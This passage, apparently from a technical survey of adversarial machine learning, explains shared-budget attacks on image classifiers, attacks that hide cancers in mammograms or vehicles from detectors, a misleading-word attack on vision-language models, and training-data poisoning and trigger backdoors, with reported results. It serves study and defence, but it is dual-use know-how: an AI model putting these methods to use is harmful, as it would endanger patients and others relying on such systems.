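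The method follows the gradient of the loss, as projected gradient descent does, but the step size can differ between images. At p = 2, it is proportional to the size of the image's gradient, measured in the dual norm, so images whose loss rises faster move further. If two images have gradients of size 3 and 1 and the budget is 1, a single step that uses the whole budget moves them by 1.34 and 0.45, whose root mean square is 1. At p = ∞, all the steps are the same size, and the method becomes ordinary projected gradient descent.

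The choice of surrogate loss matters even more when all the images share one budget than in a per-image attack. Bai and colleagues attacked leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attack. The table gives average robust accuracy.

| Attack | l-infinity, ε = 8/255 | l2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image cap, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Shared budget (p = 2), cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
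| Shared budget (p = 2), difference of logits ratio | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Shared budget (p = 2), rectified ratio | 45.46% | 61.69% |

An adversary with a shared budget can do everything a per-image adversary can, so the true accuracy under the shared budget cannot exceed 57.66% in the l-infinity column. The higher figures of 61.32% and 79.00% result from failures of the attack. Cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio keep rising after an image crosses the boundary, so the attack keeps using budget on images that the network already misclassifies. This waste is harmless under a per-image cap, because the unused budget could not have gone to another image. The rectified ratio is zero for every misclassified image, which frees the budget for the others.

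Even with the rectified ratio, the attack moves all correctly classified images at once, including some that it will never push across the boundary. The knapsack solution would leave those images unchanged. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), which concerns networks that trade to offset financial risk, handles the allocation more directly. It splits each perturbation into a size and a direction and optimises both, with a single limit on the combined sizes.

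The theory behind the attack by Bai and colleagues is a first-order approximation, so it is reliable only for small budgets. They also used it to estimate lower bounds on robust accuracy. On a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network), estimating upper and lower bounds took about half a second per 100 images, compared with 175 seconds for AutoAttack. But at a per-image budget of 8/255, the estimated lower bound for some networks was higher than the accuracy measured under attack, so it was not a true lower bound.

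### Searching first and allocating afterwards

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) separate the search for errors from the division of the budget in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, first posted in October 2025 and revised in October 2026. Their Wasserstein distributional attack works as follows:

1. For each correctly classified image, select the wrong classes with the highest logits: three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ten on ImageNet.
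2. For each of these classes, take steps of size ε/4 in the direction that most increases its logit relative to the correct one. Stop at the first misclassified point or after 16 steps, which can take the image as far as 4ε from where it started.
3. Bisect between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one, and keep the nearest misclassified point found for any of the selected classes.
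4. Once this is done for every image, solve a linear program that decides how much probability to move from each image to its misclassified version. The program maximises the error rate under the shared budget.

When each image has one misclassified version, the linear program is the knapsack problem with measured distances in place of the true ones. Measured distances are never smaller than the true ones, so the resulting accuracies are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy. The program also accepts candidates from other attacks, including several for the same image.

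The table shows the accuracy of two ResNet-18 networks trained to resist attack, with changes measured in l-infinity. The figures for p = ∞ come from AutoAttack and the others from the four steps above.

| Dataset and budget | Unaltered | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 1.30% |

With candidates from the attack by Bai and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy at p = 1 falls to 0.00%. Larger networks lose accuracy in the same way. The most robust of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, a wide residual network with 93.68% clean accuracy, kept 73.82% at p = ∞, 42.57% at p = 2 and 28.53% at p = 1.

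On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the attack at p = 1 caused the network to misclassify images that it had previously classified correctly, and these made up 71.7% of the whole test set. The budget of 8 grey levels is an average over the whole test set, so the average change to these images was at most 8/0.717, or about 11 grey levels. Many images that survive the ordinary attack would therefore be misclassified if it allowed slightly larger changes.

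The search may change some images much more, by up to 32 grey levels, which can be plainly visible. The fall from 55.54% to 12.89% therefore comes partly from allowing larger changes to some images, and does not show that AutoAttack missed all those errors within its own limit.

AutoAttack is still better for a per-image cap, where the search by Le and colleagues left the same network with 58.54% accuracy. But when they passed AutoAttack's results to the linear program, accuracy was 34.96% at p = 2 and 18.93% at p = 1, well above the figures from their own search. AutoAttack also took 104 minutes, compared with four for their search. It looks for any error within a given distance, while an adversary with a shared budget uses less of it by finding the nearest error.

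How the budget is divided also affects accuracy. Used alone at p = 2, the attack by Bai and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 network with 46.71% accuracy. Adding bisected points and results from a larger search radius, then dividing the budget with a linear program, lowered this to 31.42%. Some of this drop comes from bisection, which by itself lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points at p = 1 and p = 2, depending on the attack and dataset.

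### Why cross-entropy can rank a fragile network first

One could compare networks by their worst-case cross-entropy under the same shared budget instead of by their robust accuracy. Much of the theory of distributional robustness uses a worst-case loss this way. Le and colleagues prove two theorems about when such a comparison can go wrong, and both hold for every order p, including ∞.

The first theorem says which losses are safe. Ranking networks by worst-case loss agrees with ranking them by robust accuracy, for every test set and every budget, if and only if the loss has the form

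L = b_y + a × (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right), with a > 0

The constant b_y may depend on the correct class y, but nothing else may vary. A barely correct prediction must have the same loss as a confidently correct one. Otherwise, a network that is confidently right on most images and wrong on a few can have a lower average loss than one that is barely right on all of them. A loss of this form jumps at the decision boundary, so smooth losses such as cross-entropy cannot have it.

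The second theorem shows that the disagreement can be severe for cross-entropy and several other common losses. For each of these losses and any budget, there are a test set and two networks such that the network with almost no robust accuracy has a lower worst-case loss than the one with perfect robust accuracy.

For example, suppose there are two classes and that, in the worst case within the budget, a robust network gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every image. It classifies every image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.673. A fragile network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 10% of images and 0.49 on the other 90%. It misclassifies that 90%, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.643, because the probabilities behind its errors fall just short of 0.5 and its few correct predictions have almost no loss.

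With only two classes, cross-entropy is a reliable guide to misclassification for a single image, but not when averaged over many images. The margin, which Le and colleagues also examine, has the same problem. Its sign shows whether one image is misclassified, but its average does not show how many are. A network that is right by 10 on half its images and wrong by 0.1 on the other half has an average margin of −4.95, which looks safer than the −1 of a network that is right by 1 on every image.

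The second theorem is an existence result, and its proof uses artificial networks and test sets of one or two images, so it does not show how often real comparisons go wrong. Le and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other trained networks on the full test set. One of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 at all three orders. They also produced complete reversals for all eight pairs, but only by choosing a single image as the whole test set for each pair. These reversals show that trained networks can behave as the theorem describes, but not that such extreme cases are common.

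Gradients of smooth losses are still useful for finding misclassified images. The theorems concern what happens afterwards, when someone uses the loss to divide the budget or compare networks. For linear classifiers, it is even possible to train on the worst-case error itself. Ho-Nguyen and Wright substitute the exact distance formula into the dual bound and obtain

minimise over w and b: ε‖w‖_q + average of R(y(w·x + b))

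Here y is +1 or −1, and ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights. R is the ramp loss, which is 1 for any wrong prediction and falls steadily to 0 as the score on the correct side rises from 0 to 1. The ramp loss is not convex, so an optimiser could stop at a poor solution, but in the paper's experiments standard methods appeared to find the best one.

### Who could spend such a budget

An obvious objection is that no real adversary controls a whole distribution of images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a broader version of this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, arguing that most papers on defences against small perturbations study abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. They wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, what the attacker must preserve, and whether the attacker chooses the starting image.

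One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past software that recognises copyrighted video. He needs this particular video to pass, and his viewers will tolerate cropping or a large border. Changing another video less does not help him with this one, so a shared budget makes no sense. The same applies to someone trying to harass a person by posting a particular compromising photograph of them.

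A shared budget is also wrong when ε stands for what a human inspector would notice. An invisible change to one image does not hide a conspicuous change to another, so each image needs its own cap, and p = ∞ is the appropriate order.

A single limit on the average change needs justification. Using distributions is not itself unrealistic, since any method of producing adversarial inputs ultimately defines a distribution of inputs, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. One case that could justify the limit is an adversary who loses something with every change and cares about the total loss. The spammer described by Dalvi and colleagues comes close to this, since he sends many messages and each alteration makes a message sell less. He would sensibly accept the largest losses on the messages where an alteration gains him most, and p = 1 describes losses that simply add up.

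Another case is an adversary who sits between a sensor and the network and can alter everything that passes. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023) study this in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, with a limit on the average perturbation over the stream. The adversary can save her budget for critical moments, such as when a car approaches a stop sign or a trading algorithm is about to recommend a purchase. The knapsack solution seems to require knowing the future inputs, which she does not. However, it amounts to altering every image closer to the boundary than some cutoff, so she could approximate it if she knew the usual spread of distances. She also has an advantage that the knapsack problem leaves out, because these models base each prediction on several recent inputs, so one altered input can affect several predictions. In practice, something would still have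 to make the limit apply to the average, such as a monitor that raises an alarm when total distortion is too high.

Shared budgets can also describe unintended changes. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) give the example of lighting and weather changes, which affect some images greatly and others hardly at all. A per-image cap large enough for the worst storm would allow changes that large in every image, whereas a limit on the average change would not. They prove accuracy guarantees for shifts of this kind. But weather isn't aimed at the images nearest the boundary, so the worst distribution within the budget is likely to be far more damaging than a real weather change of the same average size.

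Bai and colleagues also suggest a statistical use. The training set is only a sample, so the true data distribution lies some Wasserstein distance away from it, and a network that performs well on every distribution within that distance will also perform well on new data. But the bound they use on the expected distance shrinks very slowly for high-dimensional data such as images. It is proportional to N^(−1/n), where N is the number of training images and n is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, this factor is 0.996, so the bound is barely smaller than for a single image. They cite later work that avoids this dependence on dimension, but only under further assumptions about the loss and the data.

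## Turning positive cases into negative ones

Robust accuracy gives false alarms and missed detections the same weight. An adversary who wants a tumour or a vehicle to go unnoticed cares only about causing missed detections, so she attacks only the positive images.

For a positive image x with score g(x), and a classifier that labels an image positive when its score is above a threshold t, she keeps to the usual budget and pixel limits and solves

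minimise over δ: g(x + δ)

The adversary succeeds if the score falls below t. With two classes, the cross-entropy of a positive image rises whenever g falls, so projected gradient descent works unchanged. With more classes, the adversary needs a targeted attack, which pushes the image into a specific class. For example, if a classifier distinguishes two types of tumour from healthy tissue, the adversary has to make it output "healthy", because a patient whose tumour is mistaken for the other type still sees a doctor.

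### How the threshold sets the distance

For a linear classifier, a correctly detected positive is (g(x) − t) / ‖w‖_q from the boundary, so the operator's choice of threshold t affects how far the adversary has to move it. In the two-pixel example, where the l-infinity distance was 0.1 with the threshold at zero, raising the threshold to 0.1 halves the distance to 0.05, and lowering it to −0.1 increases the distance to 0.15. But the lower threshold turns any harmless image with a score of −0.05 into a false positive.

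A hospital that raises the threshold to recall fewer healthy patients therefore also reduces the change an attacker must make to turn a positive case into a negative one. In a deep network, the size of this effect depends on how steeply the score changes as the input is altered. Where the score falls sharply near the boundary, lowering the threshold increases the required change very little.

### Why accuracy hides missed cases

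Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier labels positive, and the false-negative rate is the remainder. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it labels negative. If a fraction π of all cases are positive,

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

An attack that alters only positive cases lowers accuracy by the fall in sensitivity times the prevalence π. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women screened have cancer, and a classifier detects eight of them and clears 891 of the 990 others. Its accuracy is 89.9%. An adversary who hides all eight detected cancers reduces sensitivity from 80% to zero, but accuracy falls only to 89.1%. A classifier that labelled every woman negative would have an accuracy of 99%.

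Accuracy can mislead even when the classes are balanced and nobody is attacking the model. *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, published in May 2026, tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on 52 skin lesions. All three had an accuracy between 58% and 62%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled every benign lesion correctly and missed 22 of the 26 melanomas.

Results for a one-sided attack should include sensitivity before and after the attack, the threshold, and the specificity at that threshold. The choice of denominator also matters, because the share of detected positives that an attack hides excludes positives the classifier would have missed anyway.

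### Removing cancer from mammograms

The most detailed experiment with attacks in both directions is reported in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021). It used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women. The other 918 had no cancer and remained clear for at least a year. The classifier was a convolutional network based on VGG11, and no patient appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

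Zhou and colleagues trained two image generators instead of adding noise. One removed cancerous tissue from positive mammograms, and the other inserted it into negative ones. Each generator was trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learned to distinguish the altered images from real ones of the opposite class. A penalty on the squared difference from the original discouraged unnecessary changes. The discriminator started with the weights of the classifier under attack, so the method relied on some knowledge of that classifier. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train such generators on mammograms from elsewhere, but they did not test this.

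The original mammograms were up to 4,096 pixels high. Zhou and colleagues shrank them to two sizes and used a threshold of 0.5 on the predicted probability of cancer:

| | 1,728 × 1,408 pixels | 1,024 × 832 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive images detected before alteration | 44 of 74 | 43 of 74 |
| Of these, labelled negative after removal | 42 (95.5%) | 38 (88.4%) |
| Negative images labelled correctly before alteration | 319 of 364 | 303 of 364 |
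| Of these, labelled positive after insertion | 209 (65.5%) | 202 (66.7%) |

At the higher resolution, the generators reversed 251 of 363 correct predictions, or 69.1%. This combined rate is closer to the rate for negative cases because they far outnumbered the positive ones.

Based on these counts, an adversary who wanted only to hide cancers, and so altered only the 44 detected positives, would reduce sensitivity from 59.5% to 2.7% and accuracy from 82.9% to 73.3%. In a screening population where 1% of images are positive, the same attack would lower accuracy from 87.4% to 86.8%.

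Removal worked more often than insertion, but the threshold may explain part of the difference. At 0.5, the classifier missed 30 of the 74 unaltered positives, so it already tended to classify cases as negative. The positives it detected may have been closer to the boundary than the negatives. Counts at several thresholds would help to separate this effect from any real difference in difficulty, but the paper gives counts at only one threshold.

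Five breast-imaging specialists, whose experience ranged from less than one year to 14 years, then looked for the fakes in a set of 436 images, about half of them altered. They each found between 29% and 71% of the fakes, depending partly on how suspicious they were. The least experienced reader found 44% of the fakes but also mistook 39% of the real images for fakes, which is not much better than guessing. The most successful reader correctly identified 71% of the fakes and 94% of the real images.

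Training readers by showing them 100 altered images beside the originals did not help all of them. On a new set of images, one reader's detection rate rose from 35% to 51%, while another's fell from 44% to 27%. For images with cancer removed, detection rates after training ranged from 22% to 84%, although there were only 37 such images. Readers' experience did not predict how well they detected alterations in either round.

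### Whether the classifier was wrong

Using boundary distance to measure an attack assumes that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. That assumption is doubtful here, because if a generator has removed every visible sign of cancer from a mammogram, a negative label is correct for the image even though the patient still has cancer.

Zhou and colleagues labeled the altered images by what they were meant to show, so a mammogram with its cancer removed counted as negative. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. The AUC was 0.82 on the real high-resolution images and 0.94 on the altered ones. Labeling the altered images by the patients' diagnoses instead reverses every label, and the same scores then give an AUC of 0.06, meaning the classifier almost always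 scored patients with cancer lower than patients without it.

Such a case is best seen as a failure of the screening service, even if the classifier does not fail. Adversarial training would be a poor remedy, because a network that kept the label "cancer" after the cancer had been removed from the image would have to give the same label to healthy mammograms that look the same. It makes more sense to check that the file is the one the scanner produced. Comparing the image with the patient's earlier scans and clinical notes could also reveal the change, and Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists have access to these.

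All this depends on the evidence being gone. A direct test is to ask radiologists for a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues asked only whether each image was real, but Becker, Jendele and colleagues had asked for both judgments in an earlier experiment, *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018). Three radiologists rated the likelihood of cancer in original and altered mammograms, and the researchers scored the ratings against the original diagnoses.

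At 256 by 256 pixels, one radiologist's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while the other two did about as well on altered images as on originals. At 512 by 408 pixels, all three radiologists' AUCs fell, from 0.77–0.84 on the originals to 0.59–0.69 on the altered images. Completely convincing alterations would have pushed the AUC well below 0.5, because the radiologists would have rated the former cancers as healthy and the healthy breasts as cancerous. The intermediate AUCs suggest that the alterations reversed the evidence in some images but not in others. The larger images also contained visible artefacts, which allowed the radiologists to identify altered images with an AUC of at least 0.92 and may have influenced their ratings.

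### Noise that leaves the lesion visible

Ordinary adversarial noise does not raise this problem. It leaves the lesion visible, so a negative label is plainly an error, and a radiologist can catch it if they look at the image.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that such attacks need even smaller changes on medical images than on ordinary photographs. They attacked networks that classify retinal photographs, chest X-rays and close-up images of skin lesions. Their main explanation is that networks designed for large collections of photographs have far more capacity than these tasks need, which makes the loss change sharply around each image. They also attribute the vulnerability to the complex texture of some medical images.

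Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested projected gradient descent on three kinds of cancer scan. With an l-infinity budget of 0.004, about one grey level, the attack lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on chest CT scans, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms, and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI scans.

These figures cover errors in both directions and do not include sensitivity. If half the test images showed a malignancy, sensitivity could be at most twice the accuracy. It would then be below 16% for MRI, so the attack must have made the network miss most of the tumours. For CT, it could be anywhere from zero to 51%.

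Ma and colleagues also found the noise easy to detect. Simple detectors that used the network's internal features separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98. They attribute this to the attacks altering wide areas outside the lesion. Joel and colleagues trained a separate ResNet to recognise attacked images. With the same budget of 0.004, its accuracy was 100% on CT and mammograms and 90% on MRI. Their detectors did worse on smaller perturbations, which are also less likely to change the diagnosis. None of the attacks in this test was designed to evade both the detector and the classifier.

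### An attack that worked in one direction

*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack that changes a single pixel in 64-by-64-pixel images cut from microscope slides. The target was an IBM network that estimates the probability that an image shows mitosis, or cell division, which helps doctors judge how fast a tumour is growing. The attack had access only to this score and used an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the most successful changes. The test used clear cases, with initial scores of at least 0.9 for images of mitosis and at most 0.1 for images of normal tissue.

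| | Mitosis to normal | Normal to mitosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 5,343 | 80,725 |
| Search stopped after the first round | 1,594 | 80,520 |
| Search continued | 3,749 | 205 |
| Score crossed 0.5 | 3,407 | 173 |
| Score crossed 0.05 (or 0.95 in the other direction) | 895 | 0 |

By the counts Korpihalkola and colleagues report, their attack turned 64% of all the positive images they attacked negative, but only 0.2% of the negative images positive. Their published success rates are 91% and 84% because they leave out images on which the search stopped at once because hardly any pixel change affected the score. The 84% is 173 of the 205 negative images that remained, and it is doubtful because the paper gives a median final score of 0.31 for those 205. If 84% of them had crossed 0.5, the median would be above 0.5. Even if all 205 attacks had succeeded, the rate across all the negative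 images attacked would be only 0.25%.

The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate large dark blobs with mitosis. Changing one pixel cannot create such a blob, but a bright pixel inside an existing one may disrupt it. They also suggest that the mitosis images are more varied, though both explanations are speculative.

The miss rate in this experiment depends heavily on the threshold. A system that treated every score above 0.05 as positive would have missed 17% of the attacked mitosis images rather than 64%. The paper doesn't show how many false alarms such a low threshold would cause.

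### Medical attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks target lesions and false negatives more directly. *LatAtk*, from November 2025, concentrates on lesion areas, unlike the widely spread noise that Ma and colleagues found very easy to detect. In January 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* described an attack on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point instead of three colours. The attack makes the classifier label tumour regions as normal tissue and tries to keep the classifier's other predictions correct, though it does not strictly enforce this. The paper measures success by the fall in accuracy on cancer regions, which is the right measure for this goal because it is a fall in sensitivity.

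*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) calls attacks with a chosen direction "directional" and counts them among the most critical risks to medical imaging systems. Its main example is a malignant tumour that the network classifies as benign.

Newer image generators have also made larger alterations more convincing. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise in many steps. For detection of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attack reduced a DenseNet's AUC from 0.79 to 0.39 and an EfficientNet's from 0.68 to 0.40. Overall, it reduced performance more than the gradient attacks in the same test, yet its images looked more like the originals. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, by contrast, larger images had obvious artefacts.

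An AUC of 0.39 means that an X-ray with a collapsed lung usually scored lower than one without. The attack caused both false positives and false negatives, so the AUC does not show how many collapsed lungs the network missed. The altered X-rays preserved the major anatomical structures, but the collapse may have become less visible. If so, the correct label for some of these X-rays is in question, as it is for the mammograms.

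Vision-language models have a weakness that convolutional classifiers lack, because they also read text. In the test on skin lesions, a single misleading word, placed in the image or in the file's metadata, reduced the accuracy of all three models to almost zero. The models still described the lesions much as before and were no less confident. An attacker can do this without measuring the decision boundary or altering the lesion's pixels to approach it.

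Defences have changed less. A review from April 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a medical network's original performance. Joel and colleagues found that it failed to do so on two of their three datasets. When half the test images were attacked, their adversarially trained networks were 66.6% accurate on mammograms and 87.9% on MRI, below the accuracy of ordinary networks on clean images. On CT, they were 75.8% accurate, about the same as the ordinary network's 75.4% on clean images.

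### Hiding an object from a detector

A classifier has to assign every image to some class. An object detector, which finds and labels the objects in a scene, can also report nothing. It scores many candidate boxes and reports an object wherever a box scores above the threshold. To hide a car, the adversary therefore has to lower every box that would reveal it:

minimise over δ: the highest "car" score of any box that covers the car

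One remaining box above the threshold is enough for detection.

If the alteration is on the object itself, it also has to work despite camera blur and changes in distance, angle and light. Tests that feed digital images straight to a network leave out most of these conditions. The gap between digital tests and physical use was clear in August 2026, when the noRecognition project tried to hide a car from a Flock camera, a type used in the United States to record number plates. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that the project's founder, Bill Swearingen, had run 31.7 million digital tests. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*, he had beaten all 11 open-source detection models he tried. Even in these tests, a pattern that worked on one model often failed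 on others.

The street test was much less successful. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera classified the uncovered car as a vehicle with a confidence score above 90%. Swearingen said the camera saves a picture only when the score is above 75%, so the team had to get it below that. The camera still detected the car when its bodywork was covered, and at times the covering seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered so much of the car that it blocked the driver's view. Carscoops calls the result "wildly impractical".

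A human observer would also have noticed the car at once, and TechSpot points out that such a pattern does not stop the camera from recording. The false negative occurs only in the software, so the pattern protects the driver only if nobody watches the footage.

One car and one camera are too few to estimate a false-negative rate. An estimate would take repeated passes in different conditions, with and without the covering, because the camera presumably misses some ordinary cars too. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier similarly worries that most clothing sold to confuse facial recognition is "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

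## Altering a few training examples to move the boundary

To move the decision boundary of a deep network, a poisoning adversary typically alters 1% of the training images or less.

### One optimisation inside another

The adversary chooses the data, the training procedure finds the weights that fit them, and the adversary's success depends on those weights:

minimise over D′: L(w*; x_t, y_adv)

subject to: w* minimises the average loss on D′, and D′ stays within the adversary's budget

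Here D′ is the altered training set, x_t is the target image, and y_adv is the wrong class the adversary wants the network to assign to it. The budget limits how many examples she may alter and by how much. An adversary who only wants to lower overall accuracy maximises the average loss over many test images instead.

Both levels are easy to follow in a classifier that assigns each point to the class with the nearer mean. Suppose the negative training examples are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the positive ones at 5, 6, 7 and 8. The means are 1.5 and 6.5, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 4. If the adversary adds one point at 12 and labels it negative, the negative mean rises to 3.6 and the boundary moves to 5.05. The classifier now labels the positive example at 5 negative. She could instead relabel the points at 5 and 6 as negative, which changes the means to 2.83 and 7.5 and moves the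 boundary to 5.17.

A person checking the data would reject these labels. Suppose the adversary can add only points that a person would accept as negative, say those at 4 or below. One point then moves the boundary by at most 0.25, and she needs 17 to move it past 5. Clean-label poisoning is harder for the same reason.

In this example, adding one negative at position a puts the boundary at 3.85 + a/10 after training. A deep network has no such formula, so to learn how one pixel of a training image affects the final weights, the adversary would have to trace its influence through every step of training, often tens of thousands of them. She also doesn't know the random weights training will start from. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) call the direct calculation intractable for deep networks. They estimate that an earlier method, MetaPoison, required roughly 8,900 passes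 through the training data, even though it traced only two training steps at a time on 24 networks. Practical attacks therefore solve an easier problem instead.

### Flipping labels

In label flipping, the adversary changes only labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, studied an older kind of classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes while tolerating some errors. The two-level problem is hard even for this classifier, because there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and they stopped trying to check them all after a month.

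Their attack instead looks for flipped labels that have a high loss under the original classifier but a low loss under the one trained on them. It alternates between fitting a classifier to the current flips and choosing the best flips for that classifier.

Flipping 20 of 100 training labels raised the error rate of a classifier with a curved boundary from 3.2% to 32.4% on one artificial problem and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another. On the second problem, the boundary of a linear classifier tilted by almost 90 degrees. Flipping 20 labels at random instead hardly changed the error rate. Random flips in opposite directions tend to cancel out. In the nearest-mean example, swapping the labels of the points at 3 and 5 leaves the boundary at 4.

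Larger training sets offer some protection. On nine of ten real datasets, the attack had to flip a larger share of the labels to reduce the curved classifier to guessing when the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples. Random label errors also do limited damage to other simple classifiers. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 MNIST digits. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.0% for logistic regression, a linear classifier, and from 94.8% to 94.0% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

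### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, kept the labels correct and altered the images. Their adversary picks a target image t and a base image b from the class she wants for the target. She then makes a poison, an altered copy of b that a person would still label correctly:

minimise over x: ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

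Here f gives the "features", the values in the network's second-to-last layer, and β sets how closely the poison must resemble the base image. The first term moves the poison next to the target in feature space. If the base image is a dog and the target is a fish, the result still looks like a dog to a person, but its features are close to those of that particular fish.

The attack works best in transfer learning, where a developer retrains only the last layer of a trained network on new data. That layer is a linear classifier in feature space. For the network to classify the poison as "dog", training has to move the boundary past the poison, and the target next to it usually ends up on the dog side too.

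In a test on Inception v3 with 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, adding a single poisoned image made the network misclassify the chosen target in all 1,099 attacks. On average, an attack lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points and rotated the last layer's decision boundary by 23 degrees. Shafahi and colleagues caution that such a success rate is not possible in general. In this test, the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example, including the poison.

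A single poison failed when all the layers of a small AlexNet were retrained on CIFAR-10. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison moved back among the other images of its class, while the target stayed where it was. The attack worked with more poisons, each made from a different base image and blended with a faint copy of the target at 30% opacity. With 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training set, it made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. For planes and frogs, it succeeded on 53% of random targets and 70% of the planes that the network had recognised with the least confidence.

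In these successful attacks, the earlier layers moved the target's representation across the last layer's boundary, which barely rotated. In the space of images, where the target stays fixed, the boundary still moved past the target.

### Gradient matching

When a developer trains a network from random weights, the adversary has no fixed feature space to aim at. The simplest attack would be to add the target itself to the training set with the wrong label, but a person could notice this. Geiping and colleagues instead make correctly labelled images that have the same effect on the weights:

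minimise over δ₁, …, δ_P: 1 − cos(∇L(w; x_t, y_adv), Σ ∇L(w; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ))

subject to: ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for each of the P poisons

These gradients are taken with respect to the weights, not the pixels. The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction, −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are at right angles.

A training step of size α along the negative training gradient changes the adversary's loss by approximately

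−α × (training gradient · adversary's gradient)

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, each step that fits the training data also moves the network towards misclassifying the target. The gradients pointed in opposing directions on average when the data was clean, but their alignment was positive throughout training when the poisons were included. The attack calculates the poisons at only one set of trained weights, so the alignment isn't guaranteed to last, but in these experiments it usually lasted well enough.

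On CIFAR-10, altering 1% of the training images by up to 16 grey levels succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the images by up to 8 grey levels succeeded 80% of the time. Each rate was measured over ten targets, with eight newly trained networks per target. Making the ImageNet poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison.

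The poisons are spread out in feature space like clean images, whereas in feature collision they gather around the target. Geiping and colleagues found that outlier filters did little better than chance. They describe a possible attack on a luggage scanner, which would work normally except that it would label the attacker's own bag safe. This single false negative would have almost no effect on measured accuracy.

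### Backdoors

Feature collision and gradient matching cause an error on one chosen image. A backdoor attack aims for errors on every image that carries a trigger:

minimise over D′: average of L(w*; x + trigger, y_adv) over many images x

while also keeping accuracy on images without the trigger high. The simplest method is to put the trigger on some training images and relabel them as the intended class. Khan and Abusager placed a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in a corner of 5% of their training images. Across two datasets and three simple classifiers, at least 96.7% of test images with the square then received the intended label, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 points.

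This fits Tanay and Griffin's idea of a tilted boundary. The corner pixels of handwritten digits hardly vary, so tilting the boundary along them barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The poisoned examples push training toward this tilt.

In clean-label backdoors, the poisoned images keep their correct labels. This makes the attack harder because the trigger "must compete with benign target-class semantics" (*Checkerboard*, 2026). For example, an extra pattern does little to help a network classify frogs if it already recognises them by their shape. *Checkerboard* derives its trigger from a formula based on the statistics of natural images, without training a substitute network. An older method perturbs the images adversarially before adding the trigger, which makes the object's own features less useful for classification. The hidden-trigger attack uses feature collision to make poisoned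 images that show no trigger but have nearly the same features as images that do.

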